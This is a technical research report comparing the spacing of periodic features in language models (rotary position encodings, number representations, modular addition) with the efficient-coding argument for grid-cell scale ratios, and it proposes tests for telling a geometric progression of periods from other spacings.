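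The number of dimensions also fits a harmonic code better than a hierarchical one. Claude uses about six dimensions for character counts up to 150. For the number of characters left in the line, which Gurnee and colleagues studied up to 40, two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the variation. The character count therefore has nearly four times the range and uses three times as many dimensions. In a hierarchical code at the same precision, the number of modules would grow only with the logarithm of the range, so the count would need about 1.4 times as many. Two cases can't establish a rule, particularly as the model may have to represent the characters left more precisely than the count.

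## What happens to the geometric frequencies built into position encodings?

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to work out how many characters are in a line, but the designers of most language models supply each token's position as a set of waves whose periods form an exact geometric progression. Training determines how strongly the model uses each wave, and in some experiments it could also change the frequencies.

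### How the encodings work

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token. It scores each earlier token by the inner product of that token's key with the query. The higher the score, the more information the head takes from that token. Without some signal of position, a word two tokens back would get the same score as the same word two hundred tokens back.

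The original transformer, from 2017, added sines and cosines of the position to each token's embedding. These are called sinusoidal encodings. Most current language models instead use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of values, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns it through an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query and a key that are r tokens apart, the score becomes

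$$\sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert\cos(\phi_i + r\,\theta_i)$$

where qᵢ and kᵢ are the two vectors' pairs number i, φᵢ is the angle between them before turning, and θᵢ is the angle that the pair turns through per token. The score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text. Each pair contributes a wave with a period of 2π/θᵢ tokens.

Both encodings take their frequencies from the same formula:

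$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

Here d is the number of values in the vector, and b is a constant called the base. Each period is b^(2/d) times the one before. The original transformer had a base of 10,000, and Li and colleagues remark that the reason for this choice remains unclear. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) lists the bases and vector sizes of several models, and the other columns follow from the formula.

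| Model | Base b | Values per query, d | Scale ratio | Longest period (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10,000 | 256 | 1.07 | 58,000 |
| Llama-2 | 10,000 | 128 | 1.15 | 54,000 |
| Llama-3 | 500,000 | 128 | 1.23 | 2.6 million |
| Qwen3 | 1,000,000 | 128 | 1.24 | 5.1 million |

Text is one-dimensional, so the relevant comparison is the optimal grid-cell scale ratio in one dimension, which is about 2.7 for a winner-take-all decoder and 2.3 for a probabilistic decoder. All four ratios are far below both values. A winner-take-all grid code with a ratio of 1.15 would need almost three times the minimum number of neurons. At a ratio of 2.3, about 12 periods would cover the span that Llama-2 covers with 64.

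The ratio also depends on the number of dimensions in the vectors. Gemma and Llama-2 have the same base, but Gemma's query vectors have twice as many dimensions, so it has twice as many periods over nearly the same range. In the economy argument, by contrast, the best ratio doesn't change with the number of neurons.

### Position and content

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined how Gemma 7B uses its 128 rotation frequencies. Each frequency rotates one pair of coordinates in the queries and keys, and the pair's length limits how much that frequency can affect the attention score. They measured the average lengths and found that, in every layer, the low-frequency pairs were much longer than most of the high-frequency ones. The high frequencies mattered mainly in a few heads, especially in the first and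 last layers.

Some of these heads attend by position alone. One always attends to the current token and another to the token before it. A model can build a previous-token head by giving all the keys the same direction and turning the queries to line up with the key one step back. The fastest wave turns by 1 radian per token, so its contribution falls to 54 per cent of its peak one key away. The contribution of a wave that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token would barely change. Barbero and colleagues prove that no head can produce these patterns without a position encoding.

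Slow waves suit matching by content because the score stays nearly the same wherever the matching token is. A single head can use both fast and slow waves. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and relies on fast waves to detect this. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text, a behavior Barbero and colleagues attribute to a slow wave.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) tests this division by swapping blocks of text in a prompt. A head counted as positional if its attention stayed in the same places after the swap, and as symbolic if its attention followed the tokens. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, symbolic behaviour was associated with slow waves and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. At the very fastest waves, attention was almost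 uniform, which fits less well with Barbero and colleagues' account. Urrutia and colleagues also trained a small one-head transformer with only some of the frequencies. It did badly on positional tasks when it had only slow waves and on content tasks when it had only fast ones.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, argue that a model uses the waves that match the distances over which its training data contains useful information. They object to the idea that slow waves carry content rather than position, because a slow wave still changes the attention score with distance, only more gradually.

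### Which period does training favour?

A cosine wave can put distances in order only over half a cycle, because after that its values repeat in reverse. Within the half cycle, a faster wave separates distances better. If the useful information lies within W tokens, the best wave therefore has a period of 2W, the shortest period whose half cycle covers W.

Wu and colleagues tested this with small attention networks and sequences of 4,096 noisy values. The underlying value stayed constant for blocks of B positions, and the network had to retrieve the value 16 positions back. As B rose from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency the network used fell roughly as 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B used all its frequencies about equally when its weights were random, so the preference comes from training.

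Oka and colleagues found that one narrow band of waves dominates in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi models. They predict that the strongest wave will be the one that varies most over a training text of L tokens. By their calculation, that wave completes 0.58 cycles over the text, so its period is 1.7L. They number the waves from fast to slow and report that the strongest wave's number is about 1.1 times the predicted one. The periods differ by more than this, because they grow exponentially with the number. In Llama-2 the predicted number is 49 and the measured average is 53.5, which makes the actual period nearly twice the predicted one. In Qwen3 the actual period is more than five times the predicted one.

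In both accounts, the favoured period depends on the length of the text or its dependencies, not on the neighbouring periods. In the economy argument, the longest module's period similarly equals the range, but the ratio then determines all the shorter periods.

### Dropping and rescaling waves

Many of the built-in waves are so slow that they contribute little. In Llama-3, 29 of the 64 waves don't complete one cycle over the roughly 8,000 tokens of the original training texts. When Oka and colleagues stopped the slowest 16 from turning, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 2.29. Stopping the slowest 32, which included the dominant band, raised it to 84.5. Phi-3 was an exception. Stopping even the slowest tenth raised its perplexity from 2.8 to 46. Oka and colleagues suggest that its unusual, sparse attention may be the reason.

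Training without the slowest waves can even help slightly. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of the two-billion-parameter Gemma model from scratch and measured perplexity on two sets of text:

| Waves kept | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

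Other designs cut the range further. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) rotates only half of the values in each head, with periods from 32 tokens to half the training length. *CoPE* (2026) reports that softly clipping RoPE improves results both within and beyond the training length. Language models can do without their longest periods because designers gave them a range far beyond the texts they trained on, whereas a hierarchical grid code needs its longest period.

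Designers also rescale the waves so that a trained model can handle longer texts. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every frequency by the same number, which keeps their ratios unchanged. Wu and colleagues show that it helps only if the important distances grow with the text. They trained a network on lists of eight pairs to retrieve the fifth, which was both in the middle and at a fixed distance from the end. On lists of 16 pairs, the network attended to the same fixed distance. After they halved the frequencies, it attended to the middle. On strings of separate arithmetic problems, the rescaling let Llama-2-7B answer some correctly beyond its training length but lowered its accuracy throughout, because it blurred the differences between neighbouring positions.

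Language seems to suit this method. Wu and colleagues split text into longer and shorter tokens and found that the statistical dependence between tokens fell with distance in a similar way each time. If language has no characteristic distance, periods spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale would suit it whatever their ratio. A geometric progression could then match the data well without saving any neurons.

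Other methods slow down only some of the waves, which breaks the constant ratio. One leaves waves unchanged if they completed more than 32 cycles over the training length and fully rescales them if they completed less than one. *Sliding Critical Band in RoPE-based Length Extrapolation* adds that which waves need slowing depends on how far one extends the text. Since models can work with the altered frequencies, they don't seem to depend on a constant ratio, even after training with one.

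### When training can change the frequencies

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, gave each wave a learned multiplier. Their models had 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Each started with 32 waves and a base of 10,000, which gives a ratio of 1.33.

The highest frequencies stayed close to their starting values, the middle ones fell, and the lowest dropped almost to zero, so the learned frequencies were not geometric. The pattern was nearly the same across random seeds and model sizes. In modular addition, by contrast, the frequencies a network learns depend on chance. Distance in a text has a real meaning that relabeling positions cannot remove, so training favors some periods over others.

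One wave came to carry most of the information about position. In the largest model, its period grew from 838 to 4,170 tokens, about twice the training length of 2,048. It lowered the scores of distant tokens, so a slow wave can carry positional information, as Wu and colleagues argued. Removing this wave raised the loss by 0.76, while removing any other raised it by at most 0.07. In the efficient grid code, by contrast, every module contributes equally to the resolution.

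Smaller models trained on texts two and four times as long developed dominant periods roughly two and four times as long. This shows that the range affects the periods, but because the number of waves stayed at 32, it doesn't show whether a longer range requires more periods at the same ratio.

If the fastest wave kept its period of about 6 tokens, the average ratio over the range from that wave to the dominant one rose from 1.33 to 1.47, which is close to the average in rats. This average could be misleading because it combines ratios that stayed near 1.33 with larger ones in the middle of the range.

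The fast waves are also weak evidence for a constant ratio, even though they remained almost geometric. Karypis and colleagues found that the training signals from different distances largely cancel out, so the waves may have kept their frequencies only because training had little net effect on them. Starting the waves at irregular or evenly spaced frequencies would be a better test. If they then moved towards a geometric progression, training would have produced the constant ratio.

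Vision transformers also depart from the built-in pattern. *A Circular Argument* (2025) reports the frequencies that several rotary encodings learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every encoding had notable clusters at zero, a frequency that no geometric progression contains.

### Does the ratio itself help?

Karypis and colleagues also trained 217-million-parameter models with three fixed bases. The losses are averages over three random seeds.

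| Base | Scale ratio | Longest period (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.27 | 10,000 | 2.9115 |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 47,000 | 2.9046 |
| 500,000 | 1.51 | 2.1 million | 2.9008 |
| 10,000, with learned frequencies | Not constant | Not fixed | 2.8981 |

The loss falls as the ratio rises towards the one-dimensional optimum, but changing the base also changes the longest period, so the gain may come from the longer periods. The model with learned frequencies did best without a constant ratio. Oka and colleagues found no steady improvement in a similar comparison. For texts of 2,048 tokens, perplexity fell from 21.49 at a base of 2,048 to 19.71 at 500,000, then rose to 20.06 at 1,000,000. Isolating the ratio's effect would require keeping the shortest and longest periods fixed while varying the number of waves between them.

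Li and colleagues took the ratio for GridPE directly from the grid-cell argument. For images, each scale has three waves at 120 degrees to one another, like the waves that make up a grid cell's lattice, and they recommend a ratio of √e, or about 1.65. They treat this value as an upper limit, so with 16 scales in each attention head, the base can be at most e⁸, or about 3,000.

GridPE classified 67.3 per cent of test images correctly at the training resolution, compared with 66.9 per cent for a version of RoPE that encodes horizontal and vertical positions separately. Its lead was larger at some other resolutions, and it also did slightly better on three-dimensional shapes when the number of points differed from training. But the two encodings differ in the directions of their waves as well as in their scale ratio. When Li and colleagues gave every scale the same orientation instead of a random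 one, GridPE's accuracy at the training resolution fell to 66.6 per cent, just below RoPE's, so the random orientations can account for its lead there.

They also varied the number of scales, and eight per head did slightly better than 16 at the training resolution. Changing the number of scales also changes the ratio or the span of periods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio either. They didn't compare √e with other ratios over the same span.

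The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* has a much larger ratio of 10, since its periods are powers of ten, which suit decimal notation. By the grid-cell argument, this ratio is wasteful. Four of the sixteen periods are also 1 or less and divide every whole number exactly, so those waves have the same value for all whole numbers.

A version of the encoder still improved addition considerably. The language model Qwen3-0.6B trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, with these results:

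| Method | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Number encoder and extra training targets | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Labels for digit columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The extra targets, such as the length of the answer and the digits to carry, may explain part of the encoder's gain. Labelling the digit columns, which uses no waves for the numbers' values, worked better on the longest numbers. No experiment compared the encoder's periods with periods at another ratio.

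In Llama-3.2-1B, the same method made the sum's remainders after division by 2 and 5 almost perfectly readable, although the encoder has no waves with those periods. Decimal notation explains this result better than the designed ratio does, because 2 and 5 both divide 10.

### Position embeddings without built-in waves

Experiments on a designed geometric progression can show which periods a model uses and which it can do without. Because any frequencies that training leaves alone stay geometric, these experiments can't show that training would have arrived at a constant ratio. The early language models GPT-2 and BERT avoid this problem because each has a table with a separate vector for every position, and training sets all the values in it.

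GPT-2's position vectors trace a helix: they go around a circle while moving steadily in another direction. The model's designers did not build in this periodic structure, so it is better evidence of what training favours than any wave in RoPE. But a single helix has only one period, so it has no scale ratio.

Positions in a text don't wrap around, so Karkada and colleagues' theory for historical years may also apply to any further periods in GPT-2's position vectors. If so, the ratios between successive periods should shrink towards 1. A constant ratio across four or more periods would contradict that prediction, and no designed progression would explain it.

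## Do the assumptions of the grid-cell argument hold in artificial networks?

Wei and colleagues derive a constant scale ratio by assuming that every cell uses the same resources, the cells are noisy, the code's range equals its longest period, and the decoder works from long periods to short ones. In a trained network, the counterpart of a grid cell could be a single unit or one dimension of a space that many units share. The choice matters because a grid module needs more cells as its scale ratio grows, while a sine and cosine pair takes two dimensions at any ratio.

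### What a wave costs

The following recount in dimensions is an original calculation, not a published result.

Suppose several waves have a constant ratio r, and the network can read each phase to within 1/r of a cycle. As in the grid code, each wave then multiplies the resolution R by r. The number of waves is log R / log r, and each takes two dimensions:

$$D = 2\,\frac{\log R}{\log r}$$

This number keeps falling as r rises. For R = 1000, rounding up to whole waves, and with d as the grid code's coverage factor:

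| Scale ratio r | Waves | Dimensions | Grid cells divided by d | Gap between phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 19.9 | 2.00 |
| e ≈ 2.718 | 7 | 14 | 18.8 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 21.5 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 30.0 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 0.20 |
| 1000 | 1 | 2 | 1000 | 0.006 |

At a ratio of 1000, the grid code is a set of place cells, one for each position, while a single wave is enough for the network.

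Noise limits how large the ratio can be. The last column gives the distance between two points that are 1/r of a turn apart on a circle of radius 1. If the circle has radius A and the network can only distinguish points at least Δ apart, the largest workable ratio is about 2πA/Δ when Δ is small. The best ratio is therefore the largest that the noise allows, and e is not a special value. Mathis and colleagues' optimum for grid cells was also at an imposed limit, and according to Wei and colleagues, that optimum depended on the number of neurons per module and the peak firing rate.

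The recount also weakens the case for a constant ratio. If the noise allows ratios of up to 12, then for R = 1000, ratios of 10, 10 and 10 take six dimensions, and so do 12, 12 and 7. Equal ratios leave more room for error in the wave that is hardest to read, but they don't save any dimensions.

Designers have built codes with large ratios. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes one called FoNE, which stores a number as sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. To read each digit of the model's answer, FoNE compares the matching part of the output with the encodings of 0 to 9 and picks the most similar. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so a phase can be wrong by almost 18 degrees without changing the digit. A ratio of 10 needs about 60 per cent more cells in the grid-cell model than a ratio of e, which needs the fewest,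 but it needs fewer than half as many dimensions.

### Where the noise comes from

A grid cell's firing varies from moment to moment, but a trained network normally computes the same activations for the same input. Rounding limits its precision only slightly. If points 0.01 apart on a circle of radius 1 can be distinguished, the circle can represent about 600 different phases.

Other features are a more likely source of noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With twice as many features as dimensions, this minimum averages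 1 per feature, the same as a feature's squared overlap with itself. The overlaps add little noise as long as few features are active at once.

The waves for a number fit this condition badly, because they are all active whenever the number appears. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to work on every combination of k active features, the network's width must grow almost as fast as k². Fewer waves, with larger ratios between them, would reduce this problem. But a narrower network packs other features more tightly around the waves, and the added noise lowers the largest ratio that works. The best ratio could therefore change with a network's width, whereas in the grid-cell argument it doesn't depend on the number of cells.

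Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a 10,000-word vocabulary to compress and then reconstruct the list of words in a passage. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of that word. The grid-cell argument has no equivalent of this benefit, because it assumes that noise is harmful and only weakly correlated between cells.

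### When each phase needs its own unit

If each unit responds over only one part of a cycle, a larger ratio means more parts and so requires more units to cover them. This is the same requirement as in the original grid-cell argument.

Kriegeskorte and Wei explain why counting units differs from counting dimensions. Rotating a population's activity patterns can change every neuron's tuning curve without changing the distances between the patterns. A linear readout can extract the same information before and after the rotation. Individual units matter when a network has a constraint that rotation would violate, such as a ban on negative activity or a penalty for each active unit. Narrow tuning curves also spread the code over more dimensions.

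A language model's embeddings have no such constraints. They can take negative values and mix features freely. The neurons in its multilayer perceptrons are often more like grid cells. McCracken and colleagues describe how to build a network for modular addition from neurons that each respond to a single remainder. With a modulus of 91, this takes 20 neurons, 7 for the remainders after division by 7 and 13 for the remainders after division by 13. Two circles, one for each set of remainders, would need only four dimensions.

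In this construction, as in the grid-cell argument, the neuron counts for each wave add and the numbers of remainders multiply. But the number of neurons each wave needs depends on its period, not on the ratio of that period to the next. Using fewer neurons therefore favours short periods of similar length, as in a residue code. Even when each phase needs its own unit, minimising the number of neurons leads to a geometric progression of periods only if the code is also hierarchical.

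It's unclear how many neurons a frequency needs in practice. McCracken and colleagues could prove only that it needs at least one, and their experiments didn't suggest a better bound. They found that frequencies dividing the modulus sometimes had fewer neurons. Waves at these frequencies have fewer distinct phases, so the result is loosely consistent with the idea that the number of neurons needed grows with the number of phases.

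The count can also depend on how researchers describe a network. They can describe Claude's curve for character counts with about six dimensions, or with ten features from a dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues trained. Because the dictionary comes from the researchers, the model doesn't necessarily use separate resources for each feature.

### A cost for activity

A moderate ratio can return even without localised units if strong activity is costly. This is another original calculation. To keep neighbouring phases at least Δ apart, a wave with a larger ratio needs a larger circle. The squared radius, added up over all the waves, is

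$$E = \frac{\Delta^2}{4}\;\frac{\ln R}{\ln r\;\sin^2(\pi/r)}$$

For ratios of 2 or more, this quantity is smallest at a ratio of about 2.70, and for a fixed number of waves, it is smallest when the ratios are equal. It is less than 2 per cent above the minimum at a ratio of 3, about a fifth above it at ratios of 2 and 4, and nearly four times the minimum at a ratio of 10. The minimum is close to e only by coincidence, and a different rule for telling phases apart would move it. Large ratios would still give high values, because the squared radius grows roughly as r².

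Weight decay imposes a similar penalty on embeddings, because an embedding's squared length is the sum of its squared weights. A network trained with weight decay could therefore tend towards a geometric progression of frequencies, if it decodes its waves from coarse to fine.

The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues trained suggests that dimensions aren't always the scarcer resource. It arranges the digits in a pentagonal prism, which takes three dimensions, although a circle would take two. With every digit at distance 1 from the centre, the nearest digits would be 0.62 apart on a circle and 1.01 apart on a prism with the best proportions. The extra dimension therefore leaves more room for noise. This may not be why the network learned the prism, since 10 also factors into 2 and 5.

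### Range, readout and goal

The grid-cell argument assumes that every cell is periodic, so the longest module's period has to cover the whole range of values. A network can instead represent rough size along a straight line, as GPT-J does for numbers. The encoder designed in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* also has a separate term for the logarithm of a number's size, alongside its periodic terms. When rough size is represented separately, a network needs periodic features only for the finer detail, so its longest period can be much shorter than the range.

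The readout is closer to the original assumptions. Language models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding the scores from several waves amounts to multiplying several curves, each with a bump in every period. The probabilistic decoder for grid cells also multiplies such curves. But the network combines all its waves at once, so the longer waves alone don't have to resolve the ambiguity of each shorter one. This allows residue codes, which the grid-cell argument excludes.

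The grid-cell argument minimizes the number of cells needed for a given resolution, whereas training reduces prediction errors in a network of fixed width. This difference alone wouldn't change the best ratio in the winner-take-all model, because a ratio of e also gives the greatest resolution for a fixed number of cells. How training counts errors matters more. If the right answer is the token 108, ordinary training treats 109 as just as wrong as 208, but in the probabilistic grid-cell model a distant error counts for far more than a near one.

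Changing the goal can change the best code even for brain cells. Ost and Reynaud-Bouret (2023), in *Neural Coding as a Statistical Testing Problem*, asked how long someone would have to observe n cells to tell two positions apart. On a circular track of length 1, place cells can separate positions about 1/n apart, and grid cells can separate positions as little as 2⁻ⁿ apart. One grid cell per module is enough for this if each period is half the one before, because a cell's silence is also informative. But a single set of place cells can separate positions in close to the shortest possible time at many distances, and it separates distant positions sooner than nearby ones. It is not yet known whether a grid code can do the same.

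### What a logarithmic count implies

Random frequencies are enough to produce the logarithmic growth that McCracken and colleagues found in modular addition. The growth is therefore not good evidence for the economy argument, even though the number of modules in an efficient grid code also grows logarithmically.

In many codes, the number of coordinates grows logarithmically with the number of values represented, and a simple count explains why. If each coordinate can take S distinguishable values, m coordinates have at most Sᵐ combinations, so any code needs at least log R / log S coordinates to tell R values apart. Logarithmic growth puts a code within a constant factor of this minimum, but it does not determine how the periods are spaced.

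Vágó and Ujfalussy compare residue codes with hierarchical codes for grid cells. If each module's phase can be wrong by up to a tenth of a cycle in either direction, then at a random distance from the start, a module has about a one in five chance of being too close to its starting phase to distinguish the two. With randomly chosen periods, the chance that all M modules are this close is about one in 5ᴹ, so each additional module extends a residue code's range about fivefold. A hierarchical code with the same errors could have a ratio of 5 between successive periods, and each additional module would also multiply its resolution by 5. Vágó and Ujfalussy prove that the two kinds of code have the same capacity in the limit of many modules. They add that many of the best sets of periods for a residue code aren't geometric.

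The way a network chooses its answer gives another reason for the number of waves to grow logarithmically. A larger modulus n means more wrong answers, and to keep their combined probability small, the right answer's score must exceed theirs by roughly ln n. If each wave adds a fixed amount to this margin, the number of waves must also grow with ln n. This argument does not involve the ratio between periods.

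### Does economy shape trained features?

Prieto and colleagues provide the best evidence that it does, because they varied the resources directly. They created twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, much like those among the months, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct them. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own dimension.

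The networks trained on real text behaved similarly. As they became wider, the months lost their circular arrangement, although the first ten Roman numerals kept their order up to larger widths. Weight decay had much the same effect as a shortage of dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay to a network with 800 dimensions, clusters of related words that had weakened reappeared. They attribute this to the size of the weights, since giving each of d features its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them all onto m shared dimensions requires only m.

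So economy can determine whether a network has a periodic feature, but this doesn't show that economy sets the periods. In these networks, the shared dimensions capture the strongest patterns in the data, and for the months of the year those patterns form a harmonic series.

It's also uncertain how scarce dimensions are in ordinary networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) assigns each feature a fraction of a dimension, such as two fifths for each of five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane. It reports that in small models built to study superposition, these fractions add up to nearly the number of dimensions, which is the most they can reach. But these models have few dimensions by design. In larger networks, researchers often take neurons that respond to several unrelated features as a sign that dimensions are scarce. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which random starting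 weights produced such neurons even though every feature could have had its own dimension.

Modular addition provides the clearest evidence against a shortage of dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues replaced more than 90 per cent of the embedding's dimensions with their average values, accuracy fell only from 100 to 94 per cent. Removing the sines and cosines instead reduced accuracy to 3 per cent. The network had many spare dimensions, so a shortage can't explain why it used so few frequencies. Weight decay is a more plausible explanation because it can eliminate frequencies that grow slowly, but the remaining frequencies are irregularly spaced.

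Language models could save very few dimensions by using fewer periods to represent numbers. The six decimal periods in Llama take eleven dimensions, two for each period except 2, which needs only one for whole numbers. Two waves with periods of 100 and 10 could distinguish the same hundred numbers in four dimensions. Saving seven dimensions out of several thousand is unlikely to influence training much. The number base has a much larger effect, since the periods changed when Fu and colleagues trained networks in base 15 instead of base 10.

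## How can a geometric progression be told from other spacings?

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no study that directly tested whether the periods in a trained network keep a constant scale ratio. Several teams have reported ratios, but they compared them with the ratios in rats rather than with other ways of spacing the periods.

*Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) comes closest to a test. It describes a network whose units were divided into 150 blocks before it was trained to track position. The periods fell into three clusters centred on 0.41, 0.64 and 0.86, with ratios of 1.55 and 1.35 between neighbouring clusters. Both ratios are within the wide range found in rodents. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) surveys the periods in language models' representations of numbers and the analyses of grid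 cells as residue codes, but doesn't compare their spacing.

A direct test would need to find a network's periods without choosing them in advance, check that the network uses them, and compare their spacing with several alternatives.

### Choosing what to measure

The encoded quantity should have a real order and distances, because a period has no fixed length when the numbers are only labels, as in addition modulo a prime. It also shouldn't wrap around as the months do, because then only whole numbers of cycles per year are possible. Ordinary numbers are a poor choice unless the experiment also varies the notation. Positions along a track or in a line of text avoid all three problems.

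The search for periods should assume as little as possible about which periods are present. Feucht and colleagues set a good example by fitting probes for every whole-number period up to 150, but whole numbers are too widely spaced to resolve short periods well, with nothing between 2 and 3. Making each period 2 per cent longer than the last would give the same relative resolution at every scale. Covering periods from 2 to 1,000 this way would take about 315 pairs of probes.

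Probes can also find waves that aren't there. Llama's activations have 4,096 values, while the sums in this experiment ran only from 2 to 398. With so many adjustable weights, a probe might fit a wave of almost any period, so it should be tested on sums left out of its training data.

A geometric progression might come from the method used to find the frequencies rather than from the data. *FreqLens* (2026), for example, describes a forecasting method that learns 32 frequencies from data. The frequencies start in a geometric progression, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a penalty keeps neighbours apart on that scale. If the highest and lowest frequencies are fixed, a penalty of this type is usually smallest when all the gaps are equal, as they are in a geometric progression.

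### Why long periods are blurred

The frequencies in a Fourier transform are evenly spaced, so the corresponding periods get farther apart as they get longer. For a list of N numbers, the periods near T are about T²/N apart. With 1,000 numbers, the neighbours of period 10 are 9.9 and 10.1, and the neighbours of period 100 are 91 and 111. About half of all the periods the transform can measure lie between 2 and 4. A geometric progression has the same number of periods in each doubling of scale, so its longest periods fall where the transform is least precise.

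The transform can make a network's periods look harmonic, because any slow trend in the activations adds power at the longest periods, N, N/2, N/3 and N/4. Listing the strongest frequencies of a nearly straight line, like the one in GPT-J, would give scale ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.33. Subtracting the trend first reduces this problem.

The range of sums limits how precisely periods can be measured, even with a finer grid of probes. Two waves are hard to tell apart unless one completes about one more cycle than the other over the whole range. Over the sums from 2 to 398, a wave of period 20 completes about 20 cycles and a wave of period 21 about 19, so they can just be separated. A wave of period 100 completes only about four, which may be why Feucht and colleagues found a diffuse signal at long periods. Separating a period of 100 from 90 and 110 would take a range of about 1,000.

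### Checking that the network uses a period

The next step is to alter each wave and see whether the output changes as expected, because a spectral spike doesn't prove that a model can use the feature. Feucht and colleagues moved Llama's waves to the phases of a different sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so moving the waves to the phases for 6 should produce June. This worked well on average, but only when they also made the waves ten times stronger than normal, and it failed for some prompts.

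Some interventions moved several waves at once, but a test of spacing has to examine each period separately, because wrongly including or omitting one changes the ratios on either side of it. Silencing the two neurons with a period of 2 tested that period separately. It shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers, as expected if that wave distinguishes odd sums from even ones.

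The periods available for comparison also depend on the task. Ordinary addition was the only task with sums above 100, and the only one in which the period of 100 overlapped with the part of the activations that carried the answer. For days of the week, Feucht and colleagues used only the periods 2, 5 and 10, so a study of weekdays alone would have only two ratios between successive periods to compare.

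Overtones, the extra waves in any repeating pattern that isn't a pure wave, can also be mistaken for separate features. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) analyses simple recurrent networks that have to produce two frequencies with little activity and no negative values. The best solution mixes the frequencies in the same units if one is a whole-number multiple of the other, but uses separate groups of units if their ratio is irrational. In a geometric progression with a ratio of exactly 2, every frequency is a whole-number multiple of the one below it, so the periods could easily be mistaken for overtones of a single pattern. To show that they are separate features, an experimenter would have to shift one without disturbing the others.

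### A worked example

The following test is original to this report. The log gap between two adjacent periods is the natural logarithm of their scale ratio, and in a geometric progression all the log gaps are equal. Four periods, which have three log gaps, pass the test if each gap is within 20 per cent of the average gap.

To find out how often this happens by chance, hold the longest and shortest periods fixed and place the other two at random on a logarithmic scale. If the tolerance is t, written as a fraction, the probability of passing is

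$$P = \frac{2t^2}{3}$$

For a tolerance of 20 per cent, this is about 2.7 per cent. Here are the results for four sets of periods:

| Periods | Log gaps | Largest departure from average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: 20, 10, 5, 2 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.92 | 19.4% | Passes |
| Rat 14257: 98.4, 65.0, 48.4, 38.8 cm | 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 | 33.7% | Fails |
| Part of a harmonic series: c/4, c/5, c/6, c/7 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.15 | 19.6% | Passes |
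| Relabelled modular addition: 113, 37.7, 10.3, 3.14 | 1.10, 1.30, 1.19 | 8.8% | Passes |

The language model's periods pass the test for a geometric progression, but decimal notation explains them. Adding 50 and 100 gives a set of six periods that also passes, which random sets of six do only about 0.06 per cent of the time. This makes chance a very unlikely explanation but does not rule out decimal notation, so passing the test is not evidence of economy.

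The harmonic set passes because its ratios change slowly once the first few waves are left out. It clearly fails when c/8 and c/9 are added. The last set comes from Nanda and colleagues' main network, with every label multiplied by 14 and the shortest of the five periods left out. The full set of five fails with either the original or the multiplied labels.

The other two rats with four recorded modules also fail the test, with largest departures of about 26 and 23 per cent. But failing is not strong evidence against the economy argument either, because quite uneven gaps require only slightly more cells. If one gap is 20 per cent above the average and the other two are 10 per cent below it, the winner-take-all code needs only about 1 per cent more cells than with equal gaps at the best ratio. Dorrell and Whittington consider it unclear whether a geometric progression fits the brain data well.

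Four periods are also too few to distinguish the alternatives reliably. The chance of passing is 20 per cent for three periods, 2.7 per cent for four and 0.4 per cent for five. The three clusters in the 2022 navigation network fall almost exactly on the boundary.

The random periods used for comparison should follow the distribution that a network would produce by chance. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that the frequencies learned for modular addition are spread evenly over all available frequencies. Random periods for that task should therefore be drawn uniformly by frequency, not on a logarithmic scale. If the longest period is ten times the shortest, the chance that random periods pass the test then falls from 2.7 to about 1.8 per cent.

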